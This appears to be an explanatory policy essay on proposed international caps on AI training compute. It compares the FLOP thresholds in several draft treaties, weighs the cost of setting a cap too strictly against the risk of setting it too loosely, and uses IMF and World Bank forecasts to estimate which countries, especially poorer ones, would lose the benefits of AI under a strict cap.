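# Which countries pay when an international AI compute cap is set too strictly

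## What is a training-compute cap, and when is it too strict?

A training-compute cap is an agreed limit on the number of calculations that a developer may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers and campaigners have been drafting international treaties around such a cap since at least 2023, because they fear that much more capable systems could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. No cap of this kind is in force. A cap is too strict if it is set so low that people go without medicines, tools and income that safe systems would have brought them, and too loose if it lets someone train the kind of system the treaty is meant to prevent. These two mistakes may hurt different countries. A common view is that a cap that is too low harms poorer countries, while one that is too high harms everyone. Whether that is true affects who should want a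 strict cap, who could ask for compensation, and what a fair level would be.

### Training, compute and FLOP

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers called weights, often billions or trillions of them. Training means repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the network scores better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. "Compute" is the field's word for the processing power these adjustments use. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) distinguishes this total from FLOP per second, which measures how fast a machine works. A training-compute cap limits the total, so a slow cluster of chips can still exceed it by running for long enough.

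Each step up in the exponent means ten times as much compute, so 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times 10^24. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that sixteen H100s would need around a week for 10^22 FLOP. H100s are specialised AI chips from Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that pace, the same sixteen chips would need about two years for 10^24 FLOP and some 1,900 years for 10^27. A company with 100,000 of them could reach 10^27 in roughly sixteen weeks.

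A compute cap is an indirect way to limit what AI models can do. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), write that they would rather limit capability directly. But no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and after training, a dangerous model already exists. Tests for dangerous capabilities also miss the failures that nobody thought to test for, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out. Developers can, however, estimate compute in advance, and inspectors can check it because very large runs need scarce chips that a handful of firms make. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. The compute used to train the top systems grew about 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite.

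However, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which itself proposes a cap, calls total compute a "very imperfect" proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about one hundred-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2023, yet it surpasses people at that one task. The compute needed for any given capability also falls as algorithms improve. So although inspectors can check a compute cap, the limit may not match the point at which systems become dangerous.

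### The proposed levels

The ceilings in proposed agreements differ by a factor of a thousand. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states ban every system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate developers from 10^21. Scher and colleagues proposed the same ceiling two years later. Under their agreement, a developer using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit code and data for review and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. They set a lower ceiling of 10^23 for further training of existing models, since many of those models already took more than 10^24 to train and anyone can download the weights of some of them. Aguirre proposes a ban above 10^27 and reporting from 10^25.

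A comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists a ban at 10^27 and licensing from 10^25 for *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and co-authors that aims to hold off the danger for at least twenty years. It also lists a ban at 10^25 for Al Ramiah and colleagues, but their paper sets no ban. The paper mentions 10^25 as the kind of ceiling that regulatory proposals use to trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap also co-wrote that paper, so the entry may well reflect what the team had in mind, but it is weak evidence that anyone has argued for a ban at that level.

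| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Oversight from (FLOP) | Room for a model of 3 × 10^24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 | 10^21 (regulation) | No |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 (approval and monitoring) | No |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None in their own text; 10^25 according to Koopmanschap and Barten | None | Yes, if the ban is at 10^25 |
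| *A Narrow Path*, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) | Yes |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 (reporting) | Yes |

The last column uses a real model, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese system that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 for the related DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights. A ban at 10^24 would have stopped all three, while a ban at 10^27 would have allowed a run two hundred times the size of the largest. Scher and colleagues also report that between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Aguirre picked 10^27 in March 2025 partly because no trained system had reached it, so that cap would at first have stopped nothing.

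Arms control agreements have used numerical limits before, which leave less to argue about than a phrase like "dangerously large". Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warships obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of vessels, and the 150-kiloton ceiling that the United States and the Soviet Union put on underground nuclear tests in 1974.

The figures in the table are less comparable than they look. Aguirre counts the compute used to prepare data and to train any larger model that a smaller one learns from, so his 10^27 covers more than a bare training run. Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would also limit how fast a system may run, and Aguirre adds strict legal liability for the riskiest kinds of system. A cap of 10^27 therefore doesn't imply that either proposal considers everything below it safe.

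The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify models whose developers have extra duties, and a 2023 US executive order required developers to register models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until the government rescinded it. Neither made large training runs illegal. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats an international prohibition as an option that governments may want to keep open. The calls in 2026 for "pacing" frontier AI have not produced such a prohibition, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist yet.

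### Two errors, and an unknown line

Suppose that training becomes dangerous at some level of compute. A cap above that level is too loose, because a developer can obey the treaty and still cause a catastrophe. A cap well below that level is too strict, because it rules out models that would have done no great harm, and people lose income, health or knowledge they would have had without the cap. Some margin below the dangerous level is sensible, just as engineers rate a bridge for less than its breaking load.

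Nobody knows what level of training compute is dangerous. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion post to the draft, gives this uncertainty as the team's main reason for choosing low numbers. There may not be a single dangerous level. Aguirre thinks a hard cap can probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but doubts that it would stop lesser systems from causing severe disruption unless it were "quite low". A cap of 10^27 FLOP could therefore be low enough to prevent the runaway but too high to prevent the disruption.

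This leaves two ways to call a cap too strict. One is in expectation, before anyone knows. Take an invented case in which everyone agrees that 10^24 is safe and puts a 5% chance on danger beginning somewhere between 10^24 and 10^25. Raising the cap to 10^25, if developers use the extra room, brings a benefit B with a probability of 95% and a catastrophe of cost L with a probability of 5%. The lower cap is too strict in expectation if

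0.95 × B > 0.05 × L,

which is to say, if the benefit is worth more than one-nineteenth of the catastrophe. When L stands for human extinction, that is a very demanding condition. But B and L are not the same for every country. Two governments can share the 5% estimate, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether 10^24 is too strict, simply because one has more to gain or less to lose.

A cap can also be judged afterwards, but the evidence is lopsided. A disaster would show that a cap was too loose, but if everyone obeys an over-strict cap, nobody trains the larger model that would have turned out harmless. The lives and income lost to the cap therefore stay hypothetical. Models from before the cap provide some evidence. Dozens had passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues describe that level as below the point at which they expected danger, given the algorithms of the time.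 They wanted the gap as a buffer because an agreement might have to last for decades while algorithms improve. Nobody can yet measure how much of that gap is prudent and how much is excessive.

They accept the excess because they consider setting the threshold too high the worse mistake, since it could be irreversible. They therefore recommend a conservative threshold, and they concede in their introduction that the agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". Aguirre, who starts from a higher threshold, similarly concedes that cures will come later and calls that "a real cost". He still thinks waiting is the better bet, because humanity can collect the benefits once it knows how to do so safely.

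That reasoning depends on somebody eventually raising the cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that most proposals envisage an end to the restrictions because broad restrictions forgo benefits, and that a compute limit is easy to relax, since it can simply be raised once the parties meet an agreed condition. But the procedures may make a cap quicker to tighten than to loosen. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would create a security risk. A health ministry that believes the cap is causing deaths has no equivalent fast procedure, and either the United States or China could veto a change it asked for. Every year of delay in raising the cap adds to the losses from having set it too low.

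### Who pays for each error

The claim to test is that poorer countries bear most of the loss from forgone benefits, while all countries bear the harm from a catastrophe. "Poorer countries" here means those the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income. The contrast is with the frontier states, chiefly the United States and China, whose companies train the most capable models.

Either half of the claim could be wrong even if the other is right. The first half holds only if the benefits would come from models above the cap, rather than models people can already use, and would have reached poorer countries without the cap. The second half is true almost by definition if the catastrophe is extinction. It is less obvious for other dangers that Scher and colleagues list, including large cyberattacks, mass unemployment and the use of AI by police states, because these could harm some countries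 more than others.

The drafters have given little attention to which countries would bear these losses. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead and the costs to industry and financial markets among the downsides of their agreement, but not the countries that would have received the forgone benefits. Miotti includes an article on spreading the benefits of safe AI around the world, but it only requires states to work on measures in good faith. Aguirre comes closest to the issue, almost in passing, when he writes that if humanity waits, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". The exceptions include people who die during the wait from a disease that a model above the cap would have helped to cure. If most of those people live in poorer countries, there is much truth in the first half of the claim.

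## Which benefits of AI would a strict cap withhold?

A training cap stops developers from making larger models. By itself, it doesn't affect existing models, and much of what AI could do for a nurse or a tax office over the next few years may come from putting those to work. A strict cap withholds the additional benefits that future models would have brought. How large those benefits are depends on provisions that get far less attention than the compute limit itself. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets out these provisions article by article.

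### What people could still do

Under the draft, companies could still run existing models for customers in data centres that inspectors monitor, and factories could still make AI chips. A hospital or university could keep chips equivalent to up to sixteen H100s on its premises, with no inspector, and run a downloaded model on them.

It could also adapt that model. The draft caps this further training, or "post-training", at 10^23 FLOP, and runs below 10^22 need no permission. Even the lower figure allows a lot of adaptation, though it is small next to a frontier run. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one), so for a model with 70 billion weights, 10^22 FLOP covers about 24 billion tokens, several times the text of the English Wikipedia. A ministry that wants a model to handle its own forms, or to write better Amharic, would probably run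 out of text before it reached the limit.

The 10^23 limit does make it hard to turn an old model into a much stronger one. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay by Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives some idea of what could be lost. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), the essay compares three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, that were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a general index of capability. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Labs seldom publish how much compute that stage takes, so outsiders cannot tell which of these improvements would have fitted under 10^23.

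The draft restricts narrow systems less. It exempts research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials and climate modelling, as long as the research doesn't advance general capabilities. The agreement's technical body could also approve training runs above 10^24 FLOP for medical technology or self-driving cars, though the United States or China could veto them. AlphaFold would not have needed this approval. Epoch AI estimates that training the 2020 version, AlphaFold 2, took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. That is well above Aguirre's figure of a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft requires a report.

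Some provisions would still hurt people who only want to use existing AI. The draft bans research into better AI chips, better ways to make them, and more efficient algorithms for running models. Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which compounds to a factor of 7.6 over five years. If the ban stopped this trend completely, a school would pay 7.6 times as much to run the same model in the fifth year as it would have without the agreement. The real figure would be lower because old chip designs get cheaper to make, but users with little money are the most likely to be waiting for a lower price.

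Access to AI would also have conditions. If inspectors cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, they must have it switched off. Chip sales to states outside the agreement would be refused by default, and as a further step, Scher and colleagues mention barring those states from renting chips or using models remotely. A poor country that refused to sign could therefore lose some of the AI it already uses.

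Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher, but his limits on running models make his agreement stricter on everyday use. He expects most of the benefits people want from AI to come from "Tool AI", meaning powerful systems that do not combine all three of autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence.

### Why the research ban can matter more than the number

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute, which the field calls algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured it using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year, which Scher and colleagues round to three. Image classification shows a similar pace, with a halving every nine months, according to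 earlier work cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). For modern models, a 2025 estimate by Ho and others, cited in *From AGI to ASI*, is about sixfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

The choice of rate matters because its effect compounds. The calculations below assume that a cap stays at 10^24 and that developers can still improve their methods.

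| Efficiency gain per year | Gain after five years | Compute that would match a 10^24 run with today's methods | Years until a 10^24 run matches 10^27 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (research frozen) | 1 | 10^24 | Never |
| Twofold | 32 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 10.0 |
| Threefold | 243 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 6.3 |
| Sixfold | 7,776 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 3.9 |

At the sixfold rate, four years of open research would help developers more than raising the cap a thousandfold, the full range between the lowest and highest bans proposed. A negotiator who won a higher cap but conceded a research ban could easily end up with less capable models than one who accepted a lower cap and kept research open.

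Scher and colleagues want the research ban because a fixed cap with free research would let more capable, and eventually dangerous, systems through. The alternative in *The Closing Window* is to lower the threshold as efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled every year, a regulator would have to cut a 10^24 cap to about 4 × 10^21 within five years to hold capability constant. Users would be no better off than under a research ban, since in both cases the best permitted new model would be no more capable than before. People would get the gains in the table only if governments let capability rise.

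The figures are much less certain than they look. Ho and colleagues give a 95% range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so after five years a 10^24 run could be equivalent to anything from 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^27. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of average progress in one step.

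The historical rate may not apply to developers who have to stay small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88% of the efficiency gain it reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 compute levels, to two changes that improve efficiency more in larger runs: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. If only the other 12% continued under a cap, efficiency would grow about 1.14-fold a year instead of threefold, and five years of progress would not quite double what a 10^24 run could do. That is an extreme case, because a 10^24 run is already large and would still benefit from some improvements that favor larger runs. Still, the finding suggests that the table overstates what open research could achieve under a low cap. Freezing research would then withhold fewer benefits, and the level of the cap would matter more.

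### How the caps would bind on the models of 2026

Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, cites a clarification that this figure includes post-training. A cap of 10^27 would have stopped none of those models and would have left room for training runs at least ten times larger. A cap of 10^24 would have allowed a hundredth of the compute used by a model just under 10^26. Anthropic gave a ceiling rather than a figure for each model, so some of the smaller ones may have come closer to the lower cap.

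The strongest models may have used more compute. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 for one of Anthropic's largest models and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for the one whose training the company has postponed until January 2027. If he is right, a 10^27 cap would start to limit training at about that point. He is an outsider who infers his figures from prices and hardware, and he says he has lowered his earlier estimate for another Claude model because of Anthropic's announcement.

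The disclosure also supports the previous point about algorithms. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes many recent improvements to better methods and thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers begin at 10^25 FLOPs, a tenth of the level it previously supported. Models above that threshold would face oversight but would not be banned.

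The benefits withheld also depend on when the cap begins. An agreement that entered into force at the end of 2026 would leave that year's models in use, even those that exceeded the 10^24 threshold a hundredfold, so AI capabilities would stop at a far higher level than if the same cap had begun in 2023. But Scher and colleagues permitted existing models partly because those of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They say that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, an agreement must also control its use. If governments decided that a 2026 model was that dangerous, the agreement could take away benefits that people already have.

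### Why countries still adopting AI might lose little at first

A country gets nothing from a model that nobody there uses. According to one argument, if a country's clinics and firms are still learning to work with the models of 2024, it loses little for now when a cap prevents the models of 2028, and it can catch up while the cap is in place.

There is good evidence that new technology takes time to pay off. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags" even in advanced economies, although they think an explosion in capabilities has already begun. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied fifteen other technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies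 sooner.

However, a long adoption lag mostly postpones the loss. Suppose a country adopts each generation of models ten years after it appears, and a cap halts the frontier for five years. For the first ten years the country notices no change, because the models it is adopting were trained before the cap. For the next five years it has no better models to adopt. By year fifteen it is five years behind where it would have been, and it stays behind unless developers or users make up the lost time. For people who care about income in year fifteen nearly as much as income today, the delay makes the loss only slightly smaller. Under an agreement that lasts for decades, as Scher and colleagues think theirs might have to, even a slow adopter would run out of pre-cap models to adopt.

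The 45-year average also mixes up a technology's arrival with its use. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2018) separates the two and finds that, over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed in when technologies arrive but widened in how heavily people use them. AI looks like an unusually clear case of this difference. A new chatbot can reach a phone in Nairobi within days of its release, but most firms may take years to make serious use of it. A cap would affect a Nairobi software company that already depends on the best available model about as soon as it would affect one in California. It would not affect a district hospital without reliable electricity that soon, because a better model would not fix the hospital's power supply.

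This makes the adoption argument stronger for most people in poorer countries and weaker for the minority who already use AI heavily. The argument also depends on the assumption that better models don't make adoption easier, which is doubtful. A model that works reliably in Hausa, or can finish a task without a trained operator, might reach people who got little from earlier models, so a cap that delayed it could also delay their adoption of AI.

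### Cheap models and new inventions

Another problem for the argument is that cheap models often depend on large ones. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples, prepared with the help of its DeepSeek-R1 model, to improve six smaller models with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. People can run the smallest on ordinary computers. A user in a poorer country may therefore depend on a frontier model without ever using one directly.

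The draft agreement would allow much of this. Even if each of DeepSeek's examples had been 10,000 tokens long and the company had trained on them all twice, the largest of the six models would have needed about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, below the level that requires permission. Developers could therefore keep compressing today's best models into cheaper ones for some time after a cap began. But the large models that the cheaper ones learn from would stop improving, and eventually there would be little left to compress. Aguirre's rules are stricter here because they also count the larger model's compute.

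The more closely small models follow the frontier, the sooner better ones would stop appearing under a strict cap. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the performance of the best models became available on consumer hardware within about a year. If that still holds, people who rely on cheap models would notice the effects of a strict cap after a year or two, much earlier than one would expect from the history of older technologies.

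New inventions raise a harder problem, because people can benefit from them without adopting AI. A farmer can benefit from a better variety of rice without knowing that a model helped design it. The Green Revolution brought high-yielding crops to developing countries from the 1960s. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates that a ten-year delay would have left income per head in those countries 17% lower in 2010. If frontier models would soon produce anything comparable in crops, medicine or energy, a cap that delayed it by a decade would impose very large losses on people who have never used AI themselves.

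Inventions also have to spread, and they may not reach everyone. Combination therapy made HIV a survivable infection in rich countries from 1996, but most African patients waited a decade or longer for it. If a cap delayed a discovery by five years, any further delays from prices, patents and weak health systems would add to those five years.

The disagreement is over whether the inventions need models above the cap. Aguirre believes that people can create the beneficial technologies with controllable tools, and AlphaFold shows that at least one important scientific advance needed only a small, specialised system. The carve-outs in the draft by Scher and colleagues would protect such work. But a general model can read across fields, plan experiments and write the software for them, whereas a specialised model does only the task it was built for. One success with proteins is weak evidence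 that specialised systems can replace general ones. If they can, the loss from a strict cap is mostly convenience and speed. Otherwise, it includes discoveries whose value nobody can estimate in advance, and the adoption argument does little to show that poorer countries would avoid that loss.

### Has anyone put a price on a year's delay?

On 1 September 2026, forum user Charlie_Guthmann (2026) wrote in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* that he had not seen "great analysis" of how much benefit a pause would lose per unit of time. He suggested a thought experiment in which developers release the weights of the leading models and stop training new ones, but people can keep improving the software around the models, reorganising their companies, and fine-tuning each year with perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute. He asked how much lower growth in income and in capabilities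 would be after one year, or five. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, a hundredth is 10^24, ten times what Scher and colleagues would permit, so his version of a pause is milder than theirs.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), addresses a related question. It models a lab that divides its compute between customers, safety research and building stronger systems. Customers get more value when the models improve and when more chips serve them. In one policy, the lab first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows its original development path late. Customers lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, which is 13% of the five-year total, while the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. If safety research is more productive, seven and a half months of devoting all compute to it is enough, and customers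 lose 4.1%, equivalent to about two and a half months of average service.

These results come from a scenario, and many of its inputs are judgments by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The policy also cuts off customers in order to do safety research, and a training cap would not require cutting them off. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), finds that the common rule that is best for three competing labs would stretch the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. That calculation leaves out what consumers lose during the extra 51 months, so the rule could be too slow for everyone else.

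A slowdown might improve access at first. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative plan in which a company cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20% and raises the share that serves customers from about a fifth to about half. Running existing models on more chips should lower prices or loosen usage limits, which is what late adopters need most. A training cap could have a similar effect if companies kept their chips and used them to serve customers, although they buy so many partly because they expect to train larger models.

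The growth forecast by Moll and Imas gives a rough ceiling on the total income lost to a cap. They consider 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next ten to fifteen years. If those economies would have grown by about 2% without AI, then AI adds two to three percentage points, and a year in which it added nothing would leave income 2–3% lower than otherwise. A training cap should cost less than that in its first years, because much of the growth would come from firms learning to use existing models. The cost should rise later if the cap stays in place. This estimate leaves out lives that a new medicine would have saved, and Moll and Imas offer no corresponding forecast for poorer countries.

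## Which countries would lose the most?

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank mostly expect AI to raise incomes by a larger percentage in rich countries than in poorer ones. If a cap withheld the same share of AI's benefits everywhere, rich countries would therefore lose more, both in dollars and as a percentage of income. But losing $100 matters far more to someone who lives on $2,500 a year than to someone who lives on $50,000, so the smaller losses in poorer countries could still do more harm.

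### Forecasts by country group

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, estimated how much AI would raise output in each region of the world over ten years. They began with a formula for the gain in productivity, meaning the extra output a country gets from the same workers and equipment:

productivity gain = benchmark gain × relative exposure × relative preparedness × access

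The benchmark gain is what AI adds in a reference country. Exposure is the share of workers whose jobs overlap heavily with what AI can do. It is up to 60% in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation that runs from 0 to 1. The United States scores 0.77 and the low-income group about 0.35. Access equals 1 unless a country has trouble getting chips, data or software. The results then go into a model of the world economy in which firms respond by investing and trading.

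Economists disagree widely about the benchmark. For the United States, Cerutti and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.7% over ten years and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 6.8%. Cerutti and colleagues chose their own high and low cases between these two estimates.

| Region | Extra output after ten years, high case | Low case | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
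| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% | 3.6 |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% | 2.9 |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% | 2.3 |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Emerging markets in Asia, with Russia and others | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1.8 |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% | 1.5 |

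The IMF's low-income group consists of eight countries that the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income, including Bangladesh, Nigeria and Senegal. Most of the world's poorest countries are instead in the "rest of the world" group, which gains least.

The formula doesn't include training compute, but a cap would presumably lower the benchmark gain, because AI everywhere would be less capable. Each region's productivity gain would then shrink in the same proportion. The last column of the table gives a rough idea of the result. Moving from the high case to the low case reduces output by 3.6% in the United States and 1.8% in the low-income group. This comparison is only a rough stand-in for a cap, because the low case also assumes that AI spreads more slowly, and a cap that began today would leave the models of 2026 in use.

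Poorer countries could also lose through trade. On the figures above, and taking 60% as the American exposure, a low-income country's direct productivity gain would be about a fifth of the American one (26/60 × 0.35/0.77 = 0.20). Yet in the model, its output rises by half as much as American output, probably because the model links countries through trade and investment, so growth in rich countries raises incomes elsewhere. If so, a cap that slowed American growth would cost Senegal some export income even if no Senegalese firm used AI.

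Cerutti and colleagues also ran a version of the high case in which low-income countries and emerging markets other than China have only half the access to AI technology, for example because of export controls. Those countries' gains fall by about one percentage point on average, while the gains of advanced economies barely change. The American gain ends up more than three times that of the low-income group. States outside the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would be in a similar position, because they would have trouble buying chips. A training cap alone would cost rich countries a larger share of their income than it would cost poorer countries, but the accompanying trade restrictions would fall almost entirely on the poorer ones.

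The gap is wider in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing countries. The Bank attributes about two-thirds of the gap in productivity gains to wider AI adoption in advanced economies. The United Nations Development Programme has a similar worry about Asia and the Pacific. It named its 2025 report on the subject *The Next Great Divergence*, after the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest.

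These forecasts rank countries more reliably than they estimate the size of the gains. Cerutti and colleagues' high case adds about half a percentage point a year to American growth, while Moll and Imas's baseline implies two to three. The World Trade Organization projects that AI will raise global output by 12–13% by 2040, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy*, while Cerutti and colleagues' highest estimate is nearly 4% in ten years. The ranking could also change if AI learned to do manual work, which most people in the poorest countries do. Cerutti and colleagues note that robots might bring larger gains than their measure of exposure suggests.

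### Why estimates for Sub-Saharan Africa range from 0.4% to 4%

A second IMF team, Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), looked at Sub-Saharan Africa in more detail in *Unlocking the Potential*. For each sector, they multiplied together the share of tasks that AI affects, the share of firms or workers that use it, and the cost saving on each task. They estimate that under today's conditions, AI raises the region's productivity by only 0.2% over ten years, compared with about 1% in Europe and the Americas. When they include the investment that usually follows, output rises by 0.4%.

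They then relaxed the assumptions one at a time. If Africans adopted AI as widely as people in other emerging and advanced economies, productivity would rise by another 0.8%. Better farming would add a further 0.8%, and wider use in other sectors 0.3%. The total productivity gain is 2.1%, which raises output by about 4% once investment is included. A similar increase in adoption adds only 0.2% to productivity in Europe and the Americas, where more people already use AI.

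So nine-tenths of the 4% depends on changes that Africans have yet to make, such as connecting more farms and firms. Much of that would be possible with existing models. Schindler and colleagues cite a service that sends farmers AI advice by text message. After one season, its users had crop yields 16.6% higher and farm incomes 23% higher than a matched group of other farmers. The comparison was not a randomised trial, so some of the difference may be because the users were keener farmers. But the service at least shows that AI can improve farming without a larger model. A cap would threaten the gain mainly if AI turned out to need better models to reach the sectors where it now does little.

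Bazara Tech, a consulting firm working for the African Development Bank, expects AI to add $1 trillion, nearly a third of Africa's current annual output, according to WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025). That is about eight times the IMF team's high estimate and eighty times its low one. Bazara Tech says the gain depends on better data, skills and other foundations. The estimated cost of a cap to Africa depends more on which of these figures is used than on where the cap is set, within any plausible range.

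The World Bank makes the boldest claim, that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The claim is about expertise, since training enough doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers takes generations, and AI could give a nurse or a farmer some of their knowledge much sooner. It can't be a forecast of income. At the 4.1% annual growth the Bank expects without AI, output would grow to about 55 times its current level in a century, while the Bank's optimistic scenario leaves output about 8% higher after ten years than it would otherwise be.

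The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the press release for the report, says this progress depends on governments closing gaps in power, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions. It also quotes the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, as saying that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. If he is right, even a strict cap would leave most of the promised progress within reach. But small models have improved largely because frontier models have. The report notes that the smallest model roughly as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion weights in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, and that the price of using a model at that level fell from about $20 to a few cents.

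Microsoft trained the smaller model, Phi-3-mini, on about 3.3 trillion tokens, so training took roughly 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the limit in the strictest proposed ban. But some of the training text came from larger models, and the ban might have prevented those from being trained.

### Who uses AI now

People in rich countries use AI far more than people in poor countries. According to the World Bank, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The gap is wider across whole populations because fewer people in poor countries are online. Microsoft's 2025 data, which Schindler and colleagues use, cover all the major models and show a smaller gap between regions. About 30% of people in North America use AI, compared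 with 9% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 8% in South Asia. Microsoft infers these shares from activity on Windows devices and then adjusts for phone use, so they are less reliable where most people have only a phone.

AI use differs much less between countries when firms are compared. In 2026 the World Bank surveyed businesses in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States. On average, about a fifth of small firms in the six developing countries used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter of American firms. But the survey covered only formal businesses with at least five employees. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of workers are self-employed, and nearly 90% work in businesses with fewer than ten people. The survey therefore provides little information about market traders or family farms, and probably overstates how common AI use is.

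For a large share of people, the immediate obstacles have nothing to do with how good the models are:

- **Electricity.** About half the people of Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable power. Among the region's firms, 78% report regular outages, which cost them 8.4% of annual sales on average.
- **Connectivity.** In 2024, 38% of Africans used the internet, compared with 68% of people worldwide. More than two-thirds of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa have no dependable connection.
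- **Skills.** Nearly nine in ten ten-year-olds in the region cannot read and understand a simple text, and only about 9% of young people go on to higher education, against roughly 40% worldwide.

Governments in the poorest countries have also done little to prepare. By mid-2026 more than 80 countries had published national AI strategies, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries that had.

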